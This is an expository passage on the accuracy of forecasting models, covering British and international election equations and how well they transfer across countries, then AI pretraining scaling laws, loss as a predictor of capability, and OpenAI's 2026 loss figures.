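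Forecasters had reason to use the prime minister's rating before 2019. The political scientists Matthew Lebo and Helmut Norpoth reported in 2011 that it predicts the vote better than the government's rating does. Their own model relies on it and did well in 2024. Before that election, the model forecast a nine-point Labour lead when the polls showed 22 points (Western News, 2024), and Labour won by ten.

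Kenny and Lewis-Beck's own errors are less encouraging. When they predicted each election from all the others, the average error was 3.5 points with the government's rating and 3.2 with the prime minister's. Without 2019, both averages are 3.0, so the prime minister's rating does better only because of the election that prompted the change. The 2024 election allowed the first of the side-by-side comparisons that Campbell recommended. The old version, with its dummy variable, missed by 3.1 points and the new one by 4.0. A difference of 0.9 points in one election is weak evidence, but so far the change has not improved a forecast of any election that Kenny and Lewis-Beck had not already seen.

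Adjusting a model in advance for an election that looks unusual can also make the forecast worse. In January 2015 Lebo and Norpoth's model put the Conservatives 7.1 points ahead of Labour. Lebo and Norpoth then cut the lead to 3 points because the Conservatives had governed in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. The Conservatives won by 6.5 points. Fisher and Lewis-Beck, in *Forecasting the 2015 British General Election*, take this as evidence against ad hoc adjustments, which several other teams had also made that year.

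### Predicting each election from earlier ones

Testing a model by leaving out one election at a time uses later elections to predict earlier ones, which no forecaster can do. The prediction for 1979, for example, uses the 2017 result. Kenny and Lewis-Beck therefore also ran a step-ahead test on the 13 elections from February 1974 to 2019. The average error rose to 4.8 points with the government's rating and 4.3 with the prime minister's.

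The table gives the errors since 1997, where a positive number means the forecast was too high for the governing party. The last column gives the error from using that party's share at the previous election as the forecast. Kenny and Lewis-Beck made the 2024 forecasts with the two repaired equations.

| Election | Governing party | Vote (%) | Error, government's rating | Error, prime minister's rating | Error, same share as last time |
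|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Conservative | 30.7 | +5.2 | +4.7 | +11.2 |
| 2001 | Labour | 40.7 | +5.0 | +6.6 | +2.5 |
| 2005 | Labour | 35.2 | +4.4 | +3.2 | +5.5 |
| 2010 | Labour | 29.0 | +7.2 | +6.8 | +6.2 |
| 2015 | Conservative | 36.9 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| 2017 | Conservative | 42.3 | −1.1 | +2.3 | −5.4 |
| 2019 | Conservative | 43.6 | −11.9 | −6.0 | −1.3 |
| 2024 | Conservative | 23.7 | +3.1 | +4.0 | +19.9 |

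From 1997 to 2015 the original equation overestimated the governing party five times in a row, by 5.6 points on average. This pattern is consistent with a downward shift in level, and the growth of smaller parties is a plausible cause. But a forecaster who subtracted 5.6 points after 2015 would have missed by 6.7 points in 2017 instead of 1.1, and by 17.5 in 2019 instead of 11.9. Kenny and Lewis-Beck tried a more gradual correction, adding the calendar year as a predictor. This improved the fit and reduced the errors for 2001 to 2015, but increased those for 2017 and 2019, so the step-ahead test showed no overall gain.

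Before 2024, both versions of the model did worse than a naive forecast that repeats the governing party's previous vote share. The naive forecast would have missed by 3.7 points on average over those 13 elections. Some of the model's early errors are excusable, since its forecast for February 1974 relied on four coefficients estimated from five elections. With 2024 included, the naive forecast's average error rises to 4.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the model using the government's rating and 4.2 for the one using the prime minister's. The model is most useful when the governing party's vote collapses, as in 1997 and 2024, because the previous result is then a very poor guide.

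A model can also use the previous election result. Mongrain (2019), in *Reading Political Tea Leaves*, combined the governing party's last vote share with economic growth, the prime minister's rating and time in office. Leaving out one election at a time from 1959 to 2017, he got an average error of 2.28 points for the governing party, compared with 2.75 for polls taken three months before the vote. His test did not include the 2019 election, and it too had the benefit of hindsight.

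The step-ahead errors are also not a record of published forecasts. The team that built the original equation revised it for the next election, in Bélanger, Lewis-Beck and Nadeau's *A Political Economy Forecast for the 2005 British General Election*, and produced a different, two-step model in 2009. For 2015 it used another version, which included voting intentions and forecast 34 percent for the Conservatives, about 4 points too low. The original equation would have been 6 points too high.

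### The 2024 forecast and its interval

In *Election Polls versus the UK Economy*, published the day before the 2024 election, Kenny and Lewis-Beck (2024) used the prime minister's rating to forecast 27.7 percent for the Conservatives, who got 23.7. In their later article they prefer 26.8 percent, from the version with the government's rating and the 2019 dummy, because it was closer to the result. They say they had calculated both before the vote. Their comparison with the polls depends on this choice. The final polling average was 2.9 points too low, and they describe the model's error of about 3 points as similar, but the forecast they published in advance was 4.0 points too high. In the model's favor, its inputs were about six months old by then.

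Kenny and Lewis-Beck conclude that the model "holds up rather well," partly because the result fell inside the 95 percent prediction interval of 18.2 to 35.4 percent. That is weak evidence, because the interval is 17 points wide and the governing party's share varied by only about 21 points between 1955 and 2019 (from 29.0 to 49.7 percent). The interval is also too narrow if elections like 2019 can happen again, since the dummy variable for 2019 keeps that year's error out of the calculation. Treating 2019 as an ordinary election would widen the margin from ±8.6 points to about ±11.

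An interval from 18 to 35 percent covers very different outcomes. Labour won a majority in 2005 with 35.2 percent of the vote, and in 2024 it took well over 60 percent of the seats with barely a third of the vote, as the Hansard Society's *Britain Votes* notes. So the interval alone could not rule out a Conservative win if the opposition vote had split badly enough.

The model ruled out a Conservative vote share close to the party's 43.6 percent in 2019 or the governing party's average of about 41 percent. It also implied a roughly 70 percent chance that the Conservatives would fall below 29.0 percent, the lowest share for any governing party since 1955. So the model gave useful warning of a heavy defeat, though not of its size.

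Most of that warning came from the approval rating. In the version of the model that includes the prime minister's rating, dropping inflation raises the typical step-ahead error by only 0.3 points. Kenny and Lewis-Beck still regard the economy as central to forecasting British elections, and they note that it also affects approval. But that link does not help much in a year like 2019, when the government's approval rating was a poor guide to the vote.

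## Carrying election models across countries

The British equation uses the same kinds of predictors as Abramowitz's American one. Many democracies have held too few elections to estimate an equation from their own data, so a forecaster there might borrow coefficients from elsewhere. Borrowing works only if voters in different countries respond to the same conditions by similar amounts.

### Growth and the vote outside the United States

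The Danish economist Martin Paldam thought it highly desirable that "the same basic model works across countries and over time." But in a 1991 study of 197 election results from seventeen nations, he concluded that the economy has at best a very weak effect on the vote, according to Duch and Stevenson (2005) in *Context and the Economic Vote*. Twenty years later, Maloney and Pickering (2011), in *Voting and the macroeconomy*, still used his phrase "great instability" to describe the field's consensus. They also quoted a 2007 review by Christopher Anderson, which drew on earlier work by McDonald and Budge and described the effect of a bad economy on governments as "intermittent, highly contingent, and substantively small."

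In surveys from many democracies, however, people who think the economy has got worse are more likely to say they will vote against the government. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2014), in *Macroeconomics, Economic Crisis and Electoral Outcomes*, asked why national results show so little sign of this pattern. One possibility is that some people who see a strong economy do not vote, so the government does not gain their votes. Another is that earlier researchers had measured the economy badly. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck collected data on 359 elections in 31 European countries, going back to 1950 in most of Western Europe and to the 1990s in most of the former communist countries. They found that growth in the year before the election year clearly raised the combined vote of the governing parties.

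A shrinking economy also reduced support for governments much more than a growing one raised it. A straight line fitted mostly to good years would therefore understate how much support a government loses in a slump. In the invented country, the line overstated the loss because loyal supporters limited it.

A pooled result like this can hide large differences between countries. Nadeau, Dassonneville and colleagues (2019), in *Are election results more unpredictable?*, fitted the same equation separately to six democracies, using elections from 1955 to 2017. The equation predicts the governing party's or coalition's vote from polls of voting intention and from economic growth two quarters before the election. The table gives the effect of growth, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

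| Country | Elections | Effect of one point of growth (points of vote) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 0.91 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Germany | 17 | 0.72 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Britain | 17 | 0.54 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| Denmark | 21 | 0.32 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Australia | 23 | −0.08 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Canada | 20 | −0.34 | −2.3 to 1.6 |

The American effect is the largest, and only the American and German effects are clearly above zero. Applying the American slope to Australia would credit the government with almost a full point for each point of growth, where the Australian data suggest no effect. But these estimates are rough. A common effect of 0.4 lies inside all six intervals, if only just, and a standard test of whether the six effects are equal gives a p-value of about 0.07. The table also understates the economy's total influence, because poll respondents have already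 reacted to some of the growth.

The level varies more plainly than the slope. When Nadeau and colleagues pooled the six countries and left out four extreme elections, they got

vote = 15.84 + 0.58 × voting intention + 0.58 × growth + country term

The country term is 0 for Britain, 7.0 for Australia and −3.3 for Canada. With 40 percent of people intending to vote for the government and growth of 2 percent, the equation predicts 40.2 percent in Britain, 47.2 in Australia and 36.9 in Canada. These forecasts differ by up to ten points although the inputs are the same. For a seventh country, the forecaster would have no country term until that country had held some elections.

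### Why voters might respond differently

Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, started from the same "weak and inconsistent" results and proposed that voters punish a government for the economy only when they can tell who is responsible for it. What political scientists call *clarity of responsibility* is high when one party governs alone and low when several parties share the cabinet, or when opposition parties help make policy through strong legislative committees or a second chamber. They examined about a hundred elections and found that the economy affected the vote where responsibility was clear.

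Duch and Stevenson reach a similar prediction without assuming that anyone is confused. In their theory, voters try to choose competent managers of the economy, and they use recent growth as evidence of competence. Growth also depends on luck, such as a change in world demand, and voters cannot see the two parts separately. A rational voter therefore credits the government with only a fraction of any surprise in growth:

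fraction = variance of competence / (variance of competence + variance of luck)

Suppose growth is 2 points higher than normal. If competence and luck both have a variance of 1, the voter credits the government with half of the surprise, or 1 point. If the economy then opens to trade and foreign events raise the variance of luck to 4, the fraction falls to one fifth and the credit to 0.4 points. The slope in an election equation would shrink by 60 percent, even though voters care about competence as much as before. Lucas's seller reasons the same way when she infers less from a rise in her own price after prices in general become more erratic.

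Coalitions weaken the signal too. When several parties share power, the state of the economy is poor evidence about the competence of any one of them, even for a voter who knows exactly which party runs which ministry. (The paper's formal hypothesis has the economy mattering more when parties share power, which contradicts its own argument and is apparently a slip.)

The evidence that clarity of responsibility explains the differences is too disputed for a forecaster to measure clarity in a new country and adjust the slope before the first forecast. Duch and Stevenson mention a 2000 study by Royed and colleagues that found more economic voting under coalitions than under single-party governments, and a later rebuttal by Palmer and Whitten. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, see "cracks" in the idea, partly because almost all the work splits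 its data into small samples and compares them. *Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018) examined presidential elections in 18 countries and found that institutions strongly affect the economic vote there, but that the European measure of clarity does not capture how. Clarity can also change within a country, for example when a coalition replaces a single-party government, so the slope could change even in the country where the model was built.

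Maloney and Pickering suspect that much of the instability comes from how growth is measured. They separate a country's long-run trend from the booms and recessions around it. Since a government often has little control over a recession that starts abroad, voters have reason to ignore it and judge the government by the trend. In elections in the rich countries of the OECD, they found that trend growth over the previous term raised the governing party's vote, while ordinary growth figures had no reliable effect. The effect of trend growth was strongest where it was clear who was responsible.

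This would make election models easier to transfer, since one relation would hold in many countries. But the relation is harder to use in a forecast, because a forecaster needs the trend at the end of the series, where economists disagree most. They cannot yet tell whether the latest figures belong to the trend or to a temporary boom. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the 359 European elections, where ordinary growth had a strong effect. The two analyses cover different countries and control for different things, so it is hard to say which a forecaster should trust.

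### A model for the whole world

Another approach is to fit one model to every country at once. *Improving election prediction internationally* (Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer, 2017) uses data from more than 500 elections in 86 countries and polls from 146 election rounds. It covers only direct executive elections, in which people vote for the person who will lead the government, so it excludes parliamentary systems such as Britain's. The elections go back to 1945 and include some in barely democratic countries, provided that opposition was legal and voters had a choice of parties and candidates.

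In *What are the Socialist Party's chances of winning in France?*, Wojcik, Kennedy and Lazer (2017) explained the case for pooling data across countries when they forecast the 2017 French presidential election. France had held only nine direct presidential elections since 1965, too few for a good model. A pooled model, they wrote, "borrows" information from elections held elsewhere in similar economic and political circumstances.

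Kennedy and colleagues correctly predicted the winners of 80 to 90 percent of elections in out-of-sample tests, some of them with forecasts made before the vote. According to *Study suggests polling is still best predictor of election outcomes* (2017), a University of Houston press release, they submitted forecasts two weeks before each of 11 Latin American elections in 2013 and 2014 and got 10 right. In a worldwide test that began in mid-2013, they got 29 of 36 right, or 80.5 percent. Hindsight cannot have improved these forecasts, but the samples are small. Ten out of 11 is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 60 to 98 percent, and 29 out of 36 with a rate of about 65 to 90 percent.

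A rule that always picks the party in power is a useful baseline. Governments have lost about 40 percent of national elections worldwide in recent years, so the rule would be right about 60 percent of the time. If the rate is similar in direct executive elections, the rule would have predicted about 22 of the 36 correctly. The global model did better, which is evidence that something in it transfers.

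Most of its success seems to come from polls. Northeastern University's *Study* reports that a model using only up-to-date polls predicted 86.3 percent of winners in a test on 96 elections. Economic growth helped little. Although growth predicts American elections, Kennedy and colleagues found "little to suggest a global rule" for it, and only minor effects of inflation. They suggest that growth means different things in different places. It raises incomes but can bring inequality, pollution and social disruption, for which voters may blame the government.

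Polls carry over to new countries better than economic growth does because they ask people directly how they will vote, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how voters weigh the economy against everything else. The drawback is that poll-based forecasts come later. Two weeks before an election, most of what will influence the vote has already happened, whereas a fundamentals model has to forecast months ahead.

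*Electoral Victory Forecasting* (Frank, 2020) presents a global election model that doesn't use polls. Its inputs cover about 200 countries since 1950 and include economic conditions, the political system, coups, weather and the leader's time in power. Frank combined two machine-learning methods and chose their settings with step-ahead tests. The model predicted 69.58 percent of outcomes correctly on new data. It was much better at predicting incumbent victories than defeats, and often predicted a victory when the incumbent lost.

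That is only about ten points better than always picking the incumbent, and the true gain may be smaller. Frank included elections in autocracies, which incumbents seldom lose, so that rule would probably do better on his data than on democratic elections alone. His figure and those from Kennedy and colleagues come from different sets of elections, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much polls improve forecasts.

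### Calling winners and predicting vote shares

The global models are scored on calling the winner, an easier test than the American and British equations faced, so their success rates look far better. Many elections worldwide are landslides, in which a forecaster can often miss by ten points and still call the winner.

A forecaster will call fewer winners when elections are closer, even if the forecaster's errors stay the same size. Suppose the winners' and losers' shares in two-candidate races follow a bell curve centered on 50 percent, and the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the forecaster will call about 85 percent of the winners. American results from 1988 to 2012 had a standard deviation of only 3.1 points, and among elections that close, the same forecaster would call about 68 percent. A model with an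 85 percent success rate worldwide could therefore be nearly useless for predicting the next American president.

Two of the global model's forecasts were right about who would win or lose but missed the margin. In 2016 it gave Hillary Clinton an 84 percent chance of winning the popular vote. She won it by about 2 points, but Northeastern University reports that the model overestimated her margin by 5 points. American fundamentals models were closer on average that year, even though their forecasts came much earlier. In France the global model gave the governing Socialists a 21 percent chance of winning the first round and predicted they would lose by about 12 points. Their candidate, Benoît Hamon, finished 17.6 points behind Emmanuel Macron.

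### What holding office is worth

Kennedy and colleagues found stronger evidence for an incumbent's advantage than for any effect of the economy. Presidents who ran again were more likely to win, and less democratic institutions also tended to favor the party in power. But when a president stepped down, the incumbent's advantage did not carry over to the party's new candidate. This fits Campbell's suggestion that successor candidates in American elections receive only part of the credit for the president's record.

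The sign can be the opposite for governing parties. Nannestad and Paldam argue in *Cost of Ruling* that governing parties lose votes, about 2¼ percent on average, and that few facts in political economy are as robust. This puzzled them because the performance of governments is, on average, average by definition. Rational voters should expect average performance and give a government that delivers it the same vote as last time.

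The American equations give a first-term president a bonus or at least no penalty, while the British one subtracts votes from a government even in its first term. A forecaster who applied the American treatment of incumbency to a first-term European government could therefore add votes when past results support subtracting them.

The two results are compatible, however, because they are measured against different baselines. Nannestad and Paldam compare a government's vote with its previous result. Parties often enter government after an unusually good election, so some of the loss may be a return to normal. An incumbent's advantage is the difference between the vote a candidate gets in office and the vote the same candidate would have got out of office. A president can have such an advantage and still win fewer votes than last time. Before transferring a coefficient for incumbency, a forecaster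 has to know whether it refers to a person or a party, and which baseline it is measured against.

### Stability within countries

The economy's effect on votes can differ between countries and still be constant within each of them. A forecaster with a separate equation for each country needs only that constancy, and there is fairly good evidence for it. In *A changing economic vote in Western Europe?*, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2018) tested whether the economic vote had grown, because weaker class and party loyalties left more people free to react to current conditions, or shrunk, because globalization had reduced national governments' control over their economies. Using both surveys and election results, with particular attention to seven countries, they found that it had stayed the same. If both changes had happened and canceled each other out, the result would look similar, but forecasts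 would have worked just as well so far.

Nadeau and colleagues asked whether models had become less accurate as campaigns changed and voters became less loyal. They pooled 114 elections from their six democracies and tested whether the errors grew over time. They did not find "the slightest indication" that accuracy had declined. With the four most influential elections removed, the average error was 2.24 points from 1955 to 1985 and 2.45 from 1986 to 2017. The errors also showed no clear trend when they replaced voting intentions with approval ratings in the three countries that had them.

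This is fairly good evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but a gradual decline is harder to rule out. With the four elections removed, the estimated increase in error over the whole period is 0.49 points with a standard error of 0.54, so a rise of about a point and a half is still consistent with the data.

A more serious limitation is that the errors are residuals, the gaps between past results and an equation fitted to those same results. An equation fitted to the whole period can spread the error from a structural break evenly over the years before and after it. Suppose that in the invented country each point of growth was worth 2 points of vote in the first half of the period and 0.5 in the second. Least squares would estimate about 1.25. When growth was 4 percent, the equation would give 52.5. The government would have got 54 in the first half and 51 in the second, so the error would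 be 1.5 points both times and the residuals would show no decline in accuracy. But a forecaster who had fitted the equation to the first half alone would have predicted 54 in the second half and missed by 3.

A step-ahead test would catch such a break, and Nadeau and colleagues' residuals cannot replace one. When Kenny and Lewis-Beck tested the British equation, its average error was already noticeably larger if they predicted from earlier elections alone than if they also used later ones.

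Nadeau and colleagues removed four elections: the Canadian elections of 1958, 1984 and 1993 and the Danish election of 1973. This was a demanding check on the finding, because large errors in early elections could have hidden a later decline. But the removed elections include the cases in which a warning would have been most useful. In 1993 Canada's governing Progressive Conservatives collapsed, and two new parties, Reform and the Bloc Québécois, took their place in the House of Commons. In 1973 the number of parties in the Danish parliament doubled. A forecaster in either country could have used an equation whose slopes had been steady for decades and still missed by a wide margin.

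### Building a model for one country

Most forecasters outside the United States keep the general idea that voters judge the government by its record, but choose new predictors and often a new outcome to predict instead of borrowing coefficients from U.S. models. In a two-party race, one party's share determines the other's, but in a country with coalitions, forecasters must decide whether to predict results for the leader's party, the whole coalition or every party separately.

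Chaire démocratie's *Election forecasting* reports that Dutch forecasters used only polls, mainly because the party system was considered too fragmented for other methods. Denmark's many parties had also discouraged modelers. In *Election forecasts*, Nadeau and Lewis-Beck eventually modeled Danish elections from 1964 to 2015 using economic growth and voting intentions. Their model correctly favored the Social Democratic bloc in 2019.

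Germany offers the best comparison because several teams published forecasts of its February 2025 election. *Combining Forecasts for the 2025 German Federal Election* (Graefe, 2025) describes five models, four of which use some form of public opinion. The fifth, from *A Political History Forecast of Bloc Support* (Quinlan, Schnaudt and Lewis-Beck, 2025), leaves out both the economy and popularity and relies on historical patterns in the 19 elections from 1953 to 2021. Its predictors include earlier partisanship, whether a grand coalition of the two largest parties was in office, and how many states each party led. Two more represent the lasting effects of past breaks, German reunification and the 2015 refugee crisis.

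That model put the center-right CDU/CSU and the center-left SPD at 26 percent each. At the end of January, Graefe's average of polls, betting markets and models put them at 30.3 and 17.3. He suggested that the gap between the two forecasts might reveal a bias in the polls. The results were 28.5 and 16.4, so the average missed the SPD's share by less than a point and the historical model missed it by almost ten. The SPD had won 25.7 percent in 2021 and then led a coalition that broke up in November 2024. The historical model had no input that captured how unpopular that government had become. The SPD's share was also lower than any in the model's data.

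Forecasts that used opinion data could still be wrong. Marcinkiewicz and Stegmaier modeled the CDU/CSU vote in each German state using growth, religious affiliation, past results and the popularity gap between the two main candidates. Their model predicted between 31.5 and 34.6 percent for the party, at least 3 points too high. All the forecasts that Graefe collected for the Left party put it below the 5 percent needed to enter parliament, but it won 8.8 percent after a surge in the last weeks of the campaign. Jérôme, Jérôme and Lewis-Beck combined unemployment with the chancellor's popularity and voting intentions. Whether through luck or skill, they correctly predicted the overall outcome in their article's subtitle, "Merz Wins but the Grand Coalition is Back."

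*Election forecasting* (Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues, 2025) applies the political economy approach to Mexico and Ghana, where forecasters have used it much less. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term, so no sitting president is ever on the ballot and an incumbency bonus like Fair's never applies. One party held power for 71 years until 2000, and elections from that era are doubtful evidence about competitive ones. Ghana lets its presidents run for a second term but has held only nine presidential elections since it returned to multiparty politics in 1992. Fitting an equation with a constant and three predictors to nine results would leave very little data for estimating the size of its errors.

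## Scaling laws for pretraining loss, 2020 to 2026

AI developers can produce new data whenever they like, while a forecaster in Ghana has to wait years for the next election. Before paying for a large training run, developers train many small models, fit a scaling law to the results and extend it to the size they want. However many small models they train, the large one is outside the range of sizes tested, so the forecast depends on the fitted trend continuing beyond it.

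### How large a model should be

A language model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words and word fragments that make up its training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied this trade-off at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided compute well between model size and training text, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Each doubling of compute lowered loss by 3.4 percent, and a thousandfold increase would lower it by 29 percent. They also estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. This implied that developers with more compute should use most of it to train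 larger models and only a little to train on more text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used more than 400 models trained at DeepMind to estimate how the optimal number of parameters grows with compute. Its three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the earlier 0.73. The gap in recommended model size widens as compute grows. With 1,000 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.73 means using 1,000^0.73, or about 155, times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much text. An exponent of 0.5 means increasing both about 32-fold.

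DeepMind could test the difference directly. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla that had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60. The formula they fitted shows where the gain came from:

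loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. For Chinchilla it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra text lowered it by 0.088.

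### Why the first exponent was too high

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, out of both the parameter count and the compute. The embedding makes up less than 1 percent of the parameters in a model the size of GPT-3, but most of them in a very small model.

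Leaving the table out of the parameter count raises the exponent. For example, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model with 4 layers and 128 numbers per token has 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its table. A model with 8 layers and 512 numbers per token has about 25 million in its layers and 26 million in its table. The total is 7 times as large, but the count without the table is 32 times as large. If the true exponent is 0.5, the amount of training text also grows 7-fold. A researcher who ignores the table will see parameters grow 32-fold while compute grows 32 × 7, or about 225-fold. The apparent exponent is then log 32 / log 225, or 0.64, and it approaches 0.75 for even smaller models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

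Training settings also mattered. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments and corrected one feature at a time. Besides the uncounted compute in the model's last layer, they identified a long warm-up as a cause of the discrepancy. During warm-up, the size of each training step gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warm-up steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model needs only 200 million tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did. On small compute budgets, the long warm-up favored even smaller models because they could take more steps, which made the fitted line too steep. Porian and colleagues reproduced the Chinchilla exponent after also tuning the optimizer's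 settings for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the schedule for shrinking the steps later in training, but it turned out not to be essential.

So the process had not changed between 2020 and 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a straight line to a relation that curves, at least under their way of counting parameters, and the curve was hard to see among small models. The slump in the invented country caused the same kind of error.

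The forecast of loss did much better than the advice on model size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, up to GPT-3. The forecast could hold even though the advice was wrong because dividing compute poorly between model size and training data raises loss only slightly. In the Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss is just 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, so a developer could follow the wrong advice for years without seeing loss clearly miss the forecast.

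Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that their laws could not hold at every scale, because the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two crossed at about 10^24 operations, give or take perhaps a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla each used a little over half that many operations in training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not reproduce the later formula's coefficients from data they reconstructed from the charts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow, as Silver found for election forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. Their own fit still supported the paper's main recommendation, which was to increase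 parameters and training text at about the same rate.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Most people want to know what a model can do, but loss measures that only indirectly. It averages over every token in a text, while a test answer may depend on a single token. In a multiple-choice test, a model picks the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 percent and that of a wrong answer from 25 to 35 percent. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model still gets the question wrong.

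OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, however, accuracy had fallen as models grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further drop, but GPT-4's accuracy rose.

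Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing results on 46 tasks to see how common such failures are (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Findings of the language-processing conference EMNLP, 2025). Performance on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others it jumped suddenly, moved erratically, stayed flat or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes also affected the results. Measuring loss on a different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better, and a new task or experimental setup could change the shape of the relation between loss and performance.

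In December 2025, researchers at Apple replied that predicting loss as an intermediate step is part of the problem. Forecasters usually predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, so errors in the first step carry into the second. The Apple team predicted accuracy directly from compute. They found that, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.15, a model that scores 50 percent would score 61 percent with ten times the compute. The direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

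The two results can be reconciled because the Apple team increased scale while keeping the training recipe fixed, using two data mixtures, whereas Lourie and colleagues compared relations across tasks, datasets and setups. A developer who keeps the same recipe can probably forecast many benchmark scores, but has much less reason to trust the same curve after changing the recipe.

The largest change to the training recipe came after pretraining, when developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Anthropic has scored several OpenAI models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives these scores alongside OpenAI's loss figures.

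| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points at almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 scores below two of them despite its lower loss. Capability forecasts based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of this progress.

Loss is still a good predictor of capability among models that have all had reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Together, loss and release date explained 90 percent of the variance in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. So about half of the improvement would have happened without any change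 in loss, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov says the fraction may be different for closed models such as OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's loss data

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but in November *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and as one basis for limits on development.

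*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each point in the text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then averages the results. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A loss of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is 41 percent.

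In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose a forecaster had extended the old line from February to November 2026, starting from a loss of about 0.90. Over those nine months, the old slope gives a fall of 0.022 × 0.75, or 0.017, so the forecast would have been 0.88. The new slope gives a fall of 0.156 × 0.75, or 0.117, so the fitted value for November is 0.78. The forecaster would have expected the typical probability of the right token to stay near 41 percent, but it rose to 46 percent. At the old slope, a fall in loss that large would have taken more than five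 years.

The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration, because a straight line fits the earlier years poorly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99. Loss fell by about 0.09 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, as much as the old line falls in four years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So loss fell, stalled for almost three years and then fell quickly. The slope of a single line through the first two stages depends heavily on how the analyst fits it. METR now estimates the ratio at about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*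 (2026).

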